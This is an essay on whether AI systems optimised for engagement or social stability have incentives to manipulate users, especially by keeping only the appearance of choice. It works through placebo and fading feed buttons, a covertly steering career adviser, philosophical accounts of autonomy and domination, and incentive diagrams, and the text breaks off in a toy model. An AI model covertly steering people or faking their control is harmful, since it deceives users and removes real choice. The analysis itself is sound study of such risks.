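# Whether optimising AI systems have incentives to manipulate human autonomy or preserve only its appearance

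## The question and the terms it needs

Recommender systems, chatbots and other AI systems influence what people see, believe and choose, and companies train many of them to score well on some measure of how people respond. AI safety researchers, who study how such systems can cause harm, ask whether this training gives a system an incentive to manipulate its users. Part of this question concerns autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own choices. A system might score best when people can really change what it does, or it might score as well or better when they only feel that they can. The relevant literature extends well beyond computing. Philosophers have long argued over the difference between feeling free and being free, and political scientists study rulers who tolerate opposition because they benefit from it.

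### Three versions of one button

An AI system fills a feed with short videos, and under each video sits a button with the label "show me less of this". A user who has grown tired of diet videos presses it. Diet videos made up 30 percent of her feed before the press, and they would have stayed at 30 percent if she had left the button alone. What happens next depends on the version of the feed (the numbers are only for illustration):

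| Version | Share of diet videos on day 3 | Share of diet videos on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Working button | 5% | 5% |
| Placebo button | 30% | 30% |
| Fading button | 5% | 30% |

The working button changes what the feed shows. The placebo button lights up when pressed but does nothing else. The fading button changes the feed for a week, and then the feed gradually returns to what it was before.

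*Effective control* is the degree to which an outcome would have been different had the person chosen differently. The working button gives her 25 percentage points of effective control over diet videos, and the placebo button gives her none. The fading button gives her 25 points on day 3 and none on day 30, so a claim about effective control must specify a date. It must also use the feed she would have had without pressing the button as its baseline. If the baseline were the previous day's feed, a placebo button would appear to work whenever diet videos happened to go out of fashion in the week she pressed it.

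*Apparent autonomy* means the outward signs and inner feeling of choosing freely, whether or not the choice changes the outcome. The label and the little light are outward signs. The inner feeling includes what psychologists call the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's own choices, actions and their results. On the first evening, all three buttons may give her equal apparent autonomy. The opposite mismatch is also possible, since a working button that lowered the share slowly and without any sign could leave her sure that nothing had happened.

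Research on human-computer interaction (HCI) has drawn this distinction before. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviews 161 papers and sorts them by whether they deal with the material fact of control or with the experience of it. Eighty papers dealt only with the fact, 46 only with the experience, and 33 with both. The review also sorts the papers by time-scale: interactions of a few seconds, episodes of up to a few hours, and life, meaning days or more. Only studies at the last of these scales can reveal the fading button, because over a single evening of viewing it looks the same as the working one.

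The system that fills the feed is an *optimiser*: it selects actions, by training or by planning, because they score well on a stated objective. Under an *engagement goal* the objective counts clicks, time spent, return visits or favourable ratings. X, the social network, has published a formula of this kind for its "For You" feed. For each candidate post a model predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering and pressing "not interested", and the post's score is a weighted sum:

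score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

Liking, reposting and sharing carry positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting carry negative ones. A button press can affect the weighted sum if the model learns from it which posts the user will reject next. After Twitter, now X, published an earlier formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed to the high weight on predicted negative feedback and inferred that users could improve their feeds by spending some time giving such feedback.

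When a platform "maximises engagement", it can be hard to say where the maximising happens. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and separates four levels of objective. The top level is company figures such as daily active users. The second is team goals, which a platform checks over six to twelve months against a group of users who never received the new features. The third is the experiments, typically of one or two weeks, that inform whether a feature launches, and the lowest is the weights in the ranking formula. So the optimiser may be the ranking model alone, or the model together with the company's cycle of testing and retraining. A one-week launch experiment on the fading button would end before the drift began, so the company would record that the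 button works.

A *stability goal* scores a system on the absence of unrest, or on the persistence of an institution or social order. For example, a government could run the same feed, with the same videos and button, but score the system on how few viewers join a strike or a march.

### Incentive, learned behaviour and intent

Suppose an auditor discovers that the button fades. The auditor could then ask whether the objective rewards fading, whether the system has learned to make the button fade because of that reward, and whether anyone intended it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

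An *incentive* is a feature of the objective and the environment that makes a behaviour score better. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say informally that an incentive for a behaviour exists if that behaviour increases the reward the system receives in training. If the objective counts viewing time, and diet videos hold this user's attention even though she asked for fewer of them, then the feed scores better if it shows them again. This follows from the objective and how she responds to the videos, so it would be true even if nobody had trained a system yet.

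A system can fail to learn what its objective rewards. Carroll and colleagues list the usual causes: limited data, too little training, low capacity, or a local optimum, where training settles on a fairly good policy instead of reaching a better one. Behaviour can also arise without an incentive for it. A language model may imitate manipulative passages in its training text. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes three sources of text that looks persuasive or deceptive: examples in the pre-training data, direct reward during later training, and instructions in the prompt. A placebo button can also exist without any optimiser causing it, if a programmer forgets to connect the button to the ranking code.

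People can have intent, as when a product manager orders a placebo button to quiet complaints. Carroll and colleagues instead define intent for systems, saying that a system has it if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They do not claim that such a system has a mind, and they do not excuse designers for system behaviour the designers did not intend.

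There is no settled way to check for this kind of intent. Carroll and colleagues describe criteria that Hal Ashton modelled on criminal law: the system had an alternative, it could observe the result, it foresaw that its action would cause the result, and the result benefited it. With the fading button, the alternative and the benefit are fairly easy to establish. Foresight is much harder, because ranking models rarely contain anything an auditor could read as an expectation. Kenton and colleagues propose changing how the system's actions affect the world and checking whether its policy adapts. An auditor could retrain the feed on simulated users who don't get hooked by diet videos, and see whether the fading goes away. If it did, that would arguably be better evidence of learning than of planning, since training alone can produce the adaptation.

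The effect of her press can fade without any planning by the system. In a feed that scores videos by a weighted sum like the one above, the press lowers the scores of diet videos. Now and then one still gets through, and she watches it to the end. This raises the model's predictions of her viewing, and after a few weeks they outweigh a single old press. A system that did plan might produce the same curve by quickly cutting back diet videos to stop her from leaving, then slowly bringing them back once she has stopped paying attention. She could not tell the two systems apart from what she sees on the screen.

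### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), but they do not settle on one definition. A behaviour can score high on one axis and low on another.

Incentives come first because designers can change them most readily. The usual formal tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of a system's decisions, surroundings and objective. An incentive to control something appears in the graph as a path from the system's actions through that thing to its score. None of the three buttons has a fixed place on the incentive axis. An engagement goal may favour the working button if a user would otherwise quit, or the placebo if a blinking light is enough to keep her. A system scored in training only on the next click has nothing to gain from what she will want in a month, and Carroll and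 colleagues note that longer time horizons give more opportunities for manipulation. They treat incentives as neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, but expect them to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

The button that the programmer forgot to connect involves no intent. A fading button could involve any degree of it, depending on whether the drift came from old predictions or something like a plan. Carroll and colleagues see problems both in requiring intent for manipulation and in leaving it out. Requiring it makes manipulation depend on a quantity with no agreed measure, but without it, a system that tries actions at random would count as a manipulator if it once happened to do something covert, harmful and well rewarded.

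Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. On this account, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. The working button has low covertness, at least for diet videos, because she asked for a change and got it. The placebo button has high covertness because its label is false.

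How to classify the fading button depends on what its user knows. Meta announced in *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) that Threads users could post a request for more or less of a topic, and that the feed would adjust for three days. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, "show less" lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it "temporarily". A control's effect can therefore fade much as the button's does while the company is open about when it will end. It is less clear whether a line on a help page makes an ordinary user aware of anything, and Carroll and colleagues leave open what a person has to be ignorant of: the decision procedure, the training process, or the fact that a system is operating at all.

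Cunningham and colleagues distinguish controls from surveys. A control changes what the feed shows the person who uses it. A survey is shown to a small random sample of users, and platforms use the responses to train models that predict everyone's answers. They point out that platforms have used the phrases "see more" and "see less" for both. A user who mistakes a survey question for a control may think she is changing her feed when her answer has little effect on it, though the answer is useful to the platform.

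Harm is the most disputed axis. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Whether the placebo button harms her then depends on what she would have had instead. Compared with a feed with no button, the placebo leaves her with a wasted tap and a false belief. Compared with a feed with a working button, it also denies her what she asked for. That could be serious; Cunningham and colleagues observe that diet videos may be fine for many people and bad for someone with an eating disorder. The fading button is harder to judge, because by day 30 she may like diet videos again. If the feed brought that about, it is a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants that the system's own actions have caused, and her new contentment is poor evidence that she came to no harm. If she changed her mind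 for other reasons, the feed's drift back towards diet videos served her.

Some researchers avoid these judgements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring system would then count as manipulative for ordering mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, even though the pupils want that influence.

Newer definitions divide along the same lines. Suppose a health agency runs the feed and puts a placebo button under its anti-smoking videos, and some viewers quit smoking as a result. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see, which covers the button regardless of its effect on viewers' health. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding,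 which also covers the button. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates two questions, first whether something is manipulation and then whether it is wrong, and the viewers' health matters only to the second. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), by contrast, manipulation is harmful by definition, because it deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason.

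The definitions split differently over the forgotten wire, which is not deliberate and has no hidden objective. Jones and Bergen's use of "deception" still covers it, because they include false beliefs that a system causes without any strategy. It seems best, for the question of autonomy, to follow Carroll and colleagues in judging harm separately, and to call influence on belief, preference or choice *manipulation* when it is covert or bypasses the person's judgement.

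### What an optimiser can do with a choice

An optimiser can remove a choice openly, by taking away the button or posting a notice that diet videos will stay. This is not covert, but it comes close to coercion for a user who objects and has no other feed. It may also provoke reactance, the motive to resist when one's freedom seems threatened. The optimiser can instead leave the choice real, as with the working button, and accept whatever the user decides. It can also keep only the appearance of choice, as with the placebo button, and risk her finding out. The fading button starts as a real choice and becomes only an apparent one, and the user isn't told when it changes.

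Which of these scores best may well differ between the two goals. Under an engagement goal, the score falls when a user gives up and leaves, so any button that keeps her has some value, whether or not it works. Under a stability goal, her leaving may not matter, as long as she doesn't go on to organise with others. It matters more whether people feel heard, and perhaps also what their button presses reveal about who is discontented. Bennett and colleagues mention cases in which organisations gave users a "voice" and used the appearance of inclusion to lend legitimacy to goals they already had. A stability goal can also involve a much larger choice than whether to press a button, namely whether people may oppose those in charge and whether anything changes when they do.

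## Philosophical arguments on feeling free and being free

A person can feel free while making choices that change nothing, as when pressing a placebo button. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is autonomous and, if she isn't, what she lacks. Some of the best-known texts on the question describe such cases from the controller's point of view.

### Control that keeps the feeling of freedom

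Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education, advises tutors to arrange a boy's surroundings instead of giving him orders, so that he does only what he wants but wants only what the tutor has planned. "There is no subjugation so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of freedom", Rousseau wrote. He tells of a spoilt child in his care who insisted on going out alone. Rousseau arranged for neighbours to make remarks as the boy passed and for a friend to follow at a distance, then let him go.

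The tutor hides his control for practical reasons. A child under orders looks for ways around them and for weaknesses in his master, while a child who thinks he is in charge has nothing to hide, so the tutor can observe him at leisure. An optimiser could benefit in the same ways, since people who feel free resist less and reveal more.

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community whose founder, Frazier, conditions its members from childhood to want only what they can have. He calls it the freest place on earth. When a sceptical visitor asks a nursery worker whether children left out of a picnic feel jealous, she doesn't understand the question, and Frazier takes this as proof that the training works. The philosopher Robert Kane objected that the members lack freedom of the will because someone else decided what they would want. They have only freedom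 of action, meaning that nothing stops them from doing what they want.

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) distrusts the feeling of freedom. He observes that people flee or attack those who control them by punishment, so controllers who want to avoid trouble turn to rewards, and then "the feeling of freedom becomes an unreliable guide to action". A lottery can raise the same money as a tax without driving anyone to emigrate or vote the government out. Prisoners volunteer for dangerous drug trials in return for shorter sentences, and Skinner asks whether they are free when the state imposed the sentence. He thinks that something always controls behaviour, so he judges control by its consequences, including the delayed ones. He writes that the real threat is "a system of slavery so well designed that it does not breed revolt". He quotes Rousseau's advice to teachers and remarks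 that benevolence is no guarantee against the misuse of power.

In a line from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2020), Skinner noted that feeling free goes with doing the things one wants to do, then asked, "But why does he want to do them?" The question distinguishes Rousseau's tutor from the placebo button, which breaks the link between a choice and its outcome. The tutor can shape the boy's preferences while leaving that link intact, since the boy would have stayed at home if he had preferred to. Measuring effective control would therefore expose the placebo button but might miss the tutor's influence entirely.

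### An AI that adds $250

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asks how much a far more capable helper can do for people before their lives stop being their own doing. He sees two dangers. What people get could stop depending on what they choose, or they could trust the help so completely that they stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. A helper could lie about its reliability to keep people trying, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people can care about facts as well as feelings: "I want to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do".

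An AI forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if left to yourself. Its target is that you end up with at least $1,000,000, so it hands you $250 and leaves, and you go on to earn the $999,750. By simple accounting, 99.975 percent of the money is your own work. But if you had been going to idle, the AI would have forecast that too and handed you the whole $1,000,000. Compare an AI that gives you $1,000,000 outright and leaves your earnings to you:

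| | You work as forecast | You do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI that gives $1,000,000 outright | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

Yudkowsky sides with the view that an outright gift constrains you less than an AI that tops up your earnings, even though the gift is 4,000 times larger. Any money you earn adds to the gift, whereas under the topping-up AI your effort makes no difference to the total.

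This depends on a disputed reading of "if you had done nothing". Someone could object that the AI had already handed over its $250 and gone, so idling would have left you with $250. That reading holds the gift fixed, whereas in the table the gift varies with the decision that the AI forecast. Yudkowsky connects the dispute to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. People who take only the closed box reason as if the prediction follows from their decision, and the table is based on the same assumption. If the helper came back every year, the dispute would matter much less, because one idle year would show you the larger cheque.

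Yudkowsky raises a harder objection himself. An AI might hand over $1,000,000 outright because its target is for you to have exactly $1,999,750. It does what the generous AI did and leaves you with the same sum, but on his account it constrains you and the generous one doesn't. The value of the help then seems to depend on the helper's algorithm, which is a strange thing to care about and makes a good helper hard to build. He answers that people sometimes care how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. It makes no difference who cures cancer, but it may matter a good deal whether you made your own fortune. He adds that only an AI aiming at $1,000,000 would have handed over exactly $250, so the algorithm also affects how much the AI gives.

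A reader commenting under the essay gives what seems a better answer, which is that the difference lies in how the helper would have acted if you had worked more or less hard. Unlike the generous AI, the AI aiming at $1,999,750 would have given an idler nearly twice as much. Two helpers that responded identically to every level of effort would constrain you equally, whatever went on inside them. On this account, an outsider could in principle test for the difference.

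Yudkowsky himself proposes that a powerful AI could improve the rules that the world runs on, keep them stable and simple enough for people to understand, and otherwise stay out of the way. The idea comes from law, where courts follow precedent partly so that people can foresee rulings and plan around them, even when a fresh judgment might be wiser. Gravity is similarly predictable. It has no exceptions, so pilots don't pray to it, and engineers have learned to use it. He offers his proposal as a minimum that any rival scheme ought to match.

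One commenter doubted that improved rules could stay simple. A rule that nobody dies in an accident, for instance, would need something intelligent to apply it, and people would again live under a mind they couldn't understand. Choosing the rules is also a problem, because an AI that can foresee how everyone will live under each possible set comes close to choosing their lives when it picks one. Yudkowsky suggests that the wish not to be "optimized too hard" is weaker when the helper predicts the outcome in less detail. Perhaps the rule-maker should therefore forecast only roughly, but he doesn't work this out.

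### Prediction and steering

*Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?*, an April 2022 post on the forum LessWrong whose author professed to be confused, describes two futures with an aligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human and with goals that suit humanity. In the first, the system understands people so well that it determines their choices in advance. Its builders can still give it the goal of preserving the experience of choosing. The system then puts people in situations that call for honest deliberation, although the choice and its outcome are "fake" in some sense. In the second, people keep real power because the builders have limited the system or shielded human decision-making from it.

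Much of the discussion underneath is about the difference between predicting people and steering them. One reader used the example of someone taking a sip of water. If a sip at 10:04:22 were slightly better than one at 10:04:25, a system with a strict ranking of all outcomes would arrange the drinker's surroundings to get the earlier sip. A system with some slack in its preferences could predict the sip just as well without influencing it. Another reader proposed an AI that could manipulate people but whose goal is to give them as much actual control as possible. It would carry out their wishes as they meant them, with at most a pop-up asking whether they are sure.

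The post's author was not persuaded, arguing that if a system can always get people to ask for anything without coercing them, then leaving them in control would have to mean treating the human skull as a black box that the system must not influence. A reader replied that not knowing how to specify control doesn't make the idea incoherent, and thought that treating the skull as a black box was a step in roughly the right direction.

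Prediction alone does not seem to take away a person's freedom. If a friend knows that you will order the soup, you still choose it yourself. But a system that talks to people cannot avoid influencing them, and if it predicts how every possible reply will affect them, the most it can do is give those effects no weight when it selects a reply.

### One steered user and four accounts of autonomy

Suppose a government employment office runs an AI career adviser and scores it on how few people change occupation. A thirty-year-old accountant asks it whether she should retrain as a nurse. Over several months, the adviser puts articles about contented accountants at the top of her reading list and begins every answer about nursing by mentioning the night shifts. Everything it tells her is true, but by spring she wants to stay in accounting and regards this as her own decision.

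Harry Frankfurt would look at how the accountant's desires fit together. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he pointed out that people have desires about their desires. For example, an addict may crave a drug and wish that he didn't. If the craving moves him to take it, he acts against his will, whereas a person who wants to be moved by the desire that moves her acts as she wills. The accountant meets this condition because she wants to stay and is glad that she wants to. But an adviser able to produce the desire could presumably produce the gladness too. Frankfurt accepted this, holding that the causes of a person's identification with a desire have no bearing on whether she acts freely. It is true that nobody chooses the upbringing that formed her, but parents and schools rarely track each of a person's doubts and keep adjusting their approach until it goes away,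 which is most of what the adviser does.

Frankfurt also argued, in a 1969 paper, that a person can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done otherwise. In a case like his, the adviser only watches, ready to step in at the first sign that the accountant is leaning towards nursing, but no sign comes. She could not have become a nurse, yet she thought it over and decided for herself. Her position resembles that of the worker with the $250. Yudkowsky would call her steering an illusion because the outcome was fixed, while Frankfurt would call the decision hers because nothing interfered with it. These judgements are compatible, because the decision that led to an outcome can be a person's own even when they had no effective control over that outcome.

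Kane and other critics question how the adviser knows when to step in. If the early sign guarantees what she will decide, the example assumes that her decisions are determined, which is part of what is in dispute. If the sign doesn't guarantee her decision, she could still have decided otherwise. This dilemma challenges Frankfurt's conclusion about responsibility, but it would matter little to the employment office, which only needs an adviser that predicts correctly most of the time.

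John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by how it came about. According to "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), roughly, a desire is her own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she been paying attention, and if nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. So whether the accountant's wish to stay was autonomous depends on how she would react to learning what produced it. If someone showed her the reading list next to the scoring rule and she felt used, the wish was not autonomous, but if she did not mind, it may have been. One advantage of this account is that researchers can partly test it, by telling people how a system influenced them and asking whether they mind. However, months of influence may also have changed the standards by which she would judge the influence. A member of Walden Two could presumably learn exactly how he was conditioned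 and approve of every step. Christman does require that the reflection itself be free of distortion, but that requires a definition of undistorted reflection that does not rely on the person's own approval.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) treats autonomy as a combination of authenticity, meaning that a person's values are really her own, and competence, the ability to judge and plan well enough to act on them. Someone can keep her values and still lose competence. The researchers cite a study in which students wrote good peer reviews with AI prompts, then shorter and vaguer ones when the prompts stopped. They also observe that AI systems rarely give a warning when they go wrong, so a user can't tell when to start doubting them. They don't count every loss of competence as a harm, because a programmer who can no longer code unaided may still get more of what she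 wants done with an AI tool.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they were sour anyway. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, in which a person's wants shrink to fit what is available without her noticing. For example, an accountant who longs to become a nurse might learn that the local course is full and, within a month, find that she never much liked hospitals. One check is to open a place on the course. If the longing returns, her preference was adaptive; if she had learned something about nursing that put her off, it probably won't return. This matters for any system scored on contentment, because contentment rises both when a person gets what she wants and when she comes to want what is available. Leibniz, as Skinner quotes him, held that liberty consists in the power to do what one wants to do, "or in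 the power to want what can be got".

One objection to Elster is that giving up on the unattainable is often sensible. An outsider who calls someone's contentment adaptive also claims to know her wishes better than she does, and people have often used that claim to excuse paternalism. A narrower objection is that Elster's account covers wants that shrink to fit a limit. It explains little about the original story, in which the nursing course had places all along and the adviser led the woman towards one of two available options.

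Philip Pettit, the main contemporary defender of the republican theory of freedom, would ask who has power over the accountant. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected, as they see them. The employment office therefore dominates the accountant if she cannot find out what the adviser is doing, contest it or go elsewhere, even if the adviser has never steered anybody.

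Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. Many researchers hope to make such a system "friendly", meaning reliably concerned for human welfare. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that it wouldn't be enough for a friendly AI to consult people before acting. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if the government must give reasons that citizens accept, and citizens can stop it when they are unconvinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. People would be at the mercy of an AI that could turn on them, even if it never would. To preserve their freedom, it would have to be incapable of acting against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build a superintelligence with that limit.

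Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", by which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He notes that the test reveals domination only if people understand their relationships accurately. Apparent autonomy undermines that condition. Rousseau's pupil, for example, would have passed the test because he was unaware of his tutor's control.

The best reply to Sparrow accepts that a superintelligent AI would dominate people. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God, who could also interfere at will and whom nobody could remove. Anyone who would like there to be a God must therefore reject one of the argument's premises, and Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be entirely free. He imagines a future humanity, corrupted by luxury, which sets out to attack every alien civilisation that has its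 own superintelligence. An AI that cannot act against human interests would let this happen, while one that can would intervene. Luck prefers the world with the second AI. He argues that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have alongside a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so. He compares this power to the one good parents have over their children.

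Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be that sort of power, and his argument seems weakest here. People who cannot check a ruler also have few ways of learning whether it interferes for the right reasons, and if it is good at keeping up the appearance of freedom, they may not learn that it interferes at all. Luck notes, following Pettit, that domination comes in degrees, so the office could reduce it without abandoning the technology by letting people see the adviser's scoring rule, appeal against its advice and use a different adviser.

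### Lacking alternatives, being deceived and being dominated

The accounts disagree partly because they address different problems. A hiker snowed in at a mountain hut lacks alternatives, but nobody is deceiving or dominating her. Someone whose dealer sold them a car with a false mileage reading had plenty of alternatives but was deceived about one of them. The subject of an easy-going absolute monarch may have many alternatives and fully understand her situation, but the monarch still dominates her.

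Several of these can occur together. A user given a placebo button has no alternative and is deceived about that. An honest label would end only the deception. If the button works but the platform can disconnect it without notice, she has a real alternative and no false belief about today's feed, but she is still dominated, at least if she has no other feed to go to.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in "Online Manipulation" (2019), connect deception to the wider idea of hidden influence. They define manipulation as influence that covertly exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. A robber's victim has no acceptable alternative, but he knows what is happening and decides for himself to hand over his wallet. A manipulated person may keep all her alternatives while somebody else interferes with how she decides, as a magician does in a small way when he forces a card on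 a volunteer who feels that she picked it. The career adviser makes no false statement about nursing, but it hides why the accountant sees these facts in this order. If it relies on people's habit of giving weight to whatever comes first, it manipulates her on this definition.

But whether an influence is hidden may be a poor guide to how much a person loses. If the office published the scoring rule and she kept using the same reading list, the influence would no longer be hidden but might be just as strong.

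Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a choice can also be hollow when options are plentiful and nobody has lied. Ji borrows three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions. A person *opts* when she knowingly makes a life-changing and largely irreversible decision, aware of the life she is giving up. She *converts* when something coerces her into a new outlook, and she *drifts* when she slides into a new life by small steps without noticing the commitment. Ji argues that AI systems can lead people to convert or drift while everything still looks like opting. The accountant seems to have drifted, since she never felt on any one evening with the adviser that she was giving up nursing.

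Ji opens with two cases. In the first, a chatbot praised a Guangdong security guard's poems for months, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. He printed more than five hundred pages of the chats and took them by train to the company's office. In the second, a student picks computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, just as AI is making entry-level programming jobs scarcer. The guard was plainly deceived. The student's case should show something new, but it is hard to tell apart from the ordinary bad luck of choosing a career in a changing market, and Ji offers no measure that would separate the two.

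The paper does add attention to people who don't yet know what they want. A right of appeal helps someone whom a college has turned down, but does little for someone whose idea of a good life took shape in conversation with the system. Ji thinks AI systems should protect people's ability to form, test and revise their aims by stating what they cannot predict about a person's life and keeping the alternatives in view before anything becomes irreversible. This ability depends on teachers, institutions and chances to experiment, so people with few other advisers have the most to lose.

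### Steering people towards their own goals

Some people think we lose nothing by being steered towards our own goals. In the LessWrong thread, one reader asked why imperfect individuals should control a superintelligence that shares human values perfectly. A similar comment pointed out that ordinary people don't make the big decisions now, so they would give up little by letting an AI make them well. On this view, if nursing would have made the accountant miserable, the adviser did her a favour, even though its score didn't measure her happiness.

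Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, uses Kant's ethics to argue against this view. She considers a woman who refuses a medical treatment she needs because she fears the pain, though she knows the treatment is good for her on the whole. Wright criticises the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that an AI should treat human preferences as uncertain, learn them from behaviour and help to satisfy them. She fears that such an AI would conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and would then force or manipulate her into having it. A Kantian AI would accept her refusal, and only then try to help her with the fear. Both AIs might offer the same reassurance, but if it failed, only the Kantian AI would treat her refusal as final.

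Russell's defenders can reply that his AI, being uncertain, has a reason to ask before it acts, and that any strong objection the patient has to manipulation is itself a preference for the AI to satisfy. Wright concedes part of this, but says the AI would then at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. Yudkowsky answers more directly that if a person wants to steer her own life, an AI that steers her to all her other goals has failed at that one. The claim that nothing is lost therefore holds where a person doesn't care who does the steering. For most people, that probably includes curing cancer but not choosing a career or a spouse.

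This answer relies on the person continuing to want to direct her own choices. A system rewarded for satisfying preferences could satisfy that wish, or it could weaken it until she no longer minded being steered. If it weakened the wish successfully, she would endorse her situation and so pass Frankfurt's test. She would fail Christman's only if she could still look back on how she had changed and object to it.

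## When an optimiser gains from real, apparent or no choice

Whether an engagement goal favours real choice, apparent choice or open steering depends on what the score responds to and how strongly. Graphs can settle part of this question, but the rest requires numerical values.

### Paths from a decision to a score

In a causal influence diagram, decision nodes stand for what a system or person chooses, utility nodes for what counts towards the score, and other nodes for anything else that matters in the situation. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results. Student illness also affects attendance, but no arrow runs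 from the lecturer's decision to illness.

The lecturer would benefit from a magical power to keep students healthy, and earlier work counted this as an incentive. By that reasoning, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. Carey and colleagues thought that this overstated what shapes behaviour. They therefore say that a system has an incentive to control a variable only if the variable affects the score and the decision affects the variable.

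Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive and prove a simple test for it. A diagram with one decision admits such an incentive on a variable X if and only if you can follow the arrows forwards from the decision, through X, to a utility node:

decision → … → X → … → utility

The choice of a whole policy can count as the one decision, so the test also covers systems that act many times.

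The definition behind the test compares a policy's expected score with what it would be if X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision and everything else stayed the same. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if the two scores differ for every optimal policy.

In their main example, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect a user's clicks both directly and through her opinions, so the recommender may gain by changing her opinions. For example, it could show posts that stir strong emotions, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The opinions she held before seeing any posts also affect her clicks, but the recommender can't change those.

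If the diagram is right and no path runs through a variable, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If there is a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion can't compare the strength of incentives, and that drawing the graph requires already knowing the causal relationships. Carroll and colleagues add that it is often unclear what the nodes should be, since a system may not separate a person's preferences from her beliefs as a diagram does.

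### Felt freedom and the button

Neither paper applies the criterion to how free a person feels, so the diagram below extends their method and is not a published result. It describes the "show me less of this" button under the diet videos. The system chooses the design of the feed, including whether the button lights up and whether it is connected to anything. Its score is total viewing time.

feed design → felt freedom → user stays → viewing time

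feed design → effective control

If the user judges the button only by its light, the diagram has a path to the score through felt freedom, because a user who feels free is more likely to stay and keep watching. No path to the score runs through effective control, so the system has no incentive to provide or remove it, and connecting the button would not change the score.

If the user lost control in this way, the loss would be a side effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, describe a man called Bob who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. By their definition, Bob did not intend to destroy the car, because he would have had the same reason to start the fire even if the car was going to be destroyed anyway. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome in this sense only if the diagram admits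 a control incentive on it. A search for intentions or incentives could therefore miss the user's loss of control.

Now suppose she keeps a rough count of diet videos and feels free only if the number falls. This adds an arrow from effective control to felt freedom, and the path from the decision to the score now runs through both. The system gains from giving her real control, but only to the extent that her feeling depends on it. If she stops counting after the first week, her feeling depends on her control on day 3 but not on day 30, so a button whose effect fades later would retain her as well as one that keeps working.

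Effective control can also affect viewing time directly, rather than through the feeling. A working button might remove videos that would have held her attention, in which case the system gains by withholding control. It might instead help the feed find videos she enjoys more, in which case the system gains by giving control. The diagram is the same in both cases, so you need to know how much each policy earns and how many users it loses to tell them apart.

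### A toy model with three policies

Let each policy earn *r* per period, and let the user stay for another period with probability *s*. The expected total is then

r + rs + rs² + … = r / (1 − s)

Under open steering, the feed announces that it will go on showing whatever holds attention longest. It earns a lot while people stay, but three in ten leave each period, perhaps from reactance. Under real choice, far fewer people leave, but the feed earns less because they use the button to remove videos that would have held their attention. Under apparent choice, just as few people leave as under real choice, and the feed earns almost as much as under open steering. All the numbers are invented.

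| Policy | *r* | *s* | Total | First period only | Total with captive users | Total with 5% risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open steering | 0.9 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.9 | 18 | 3 |
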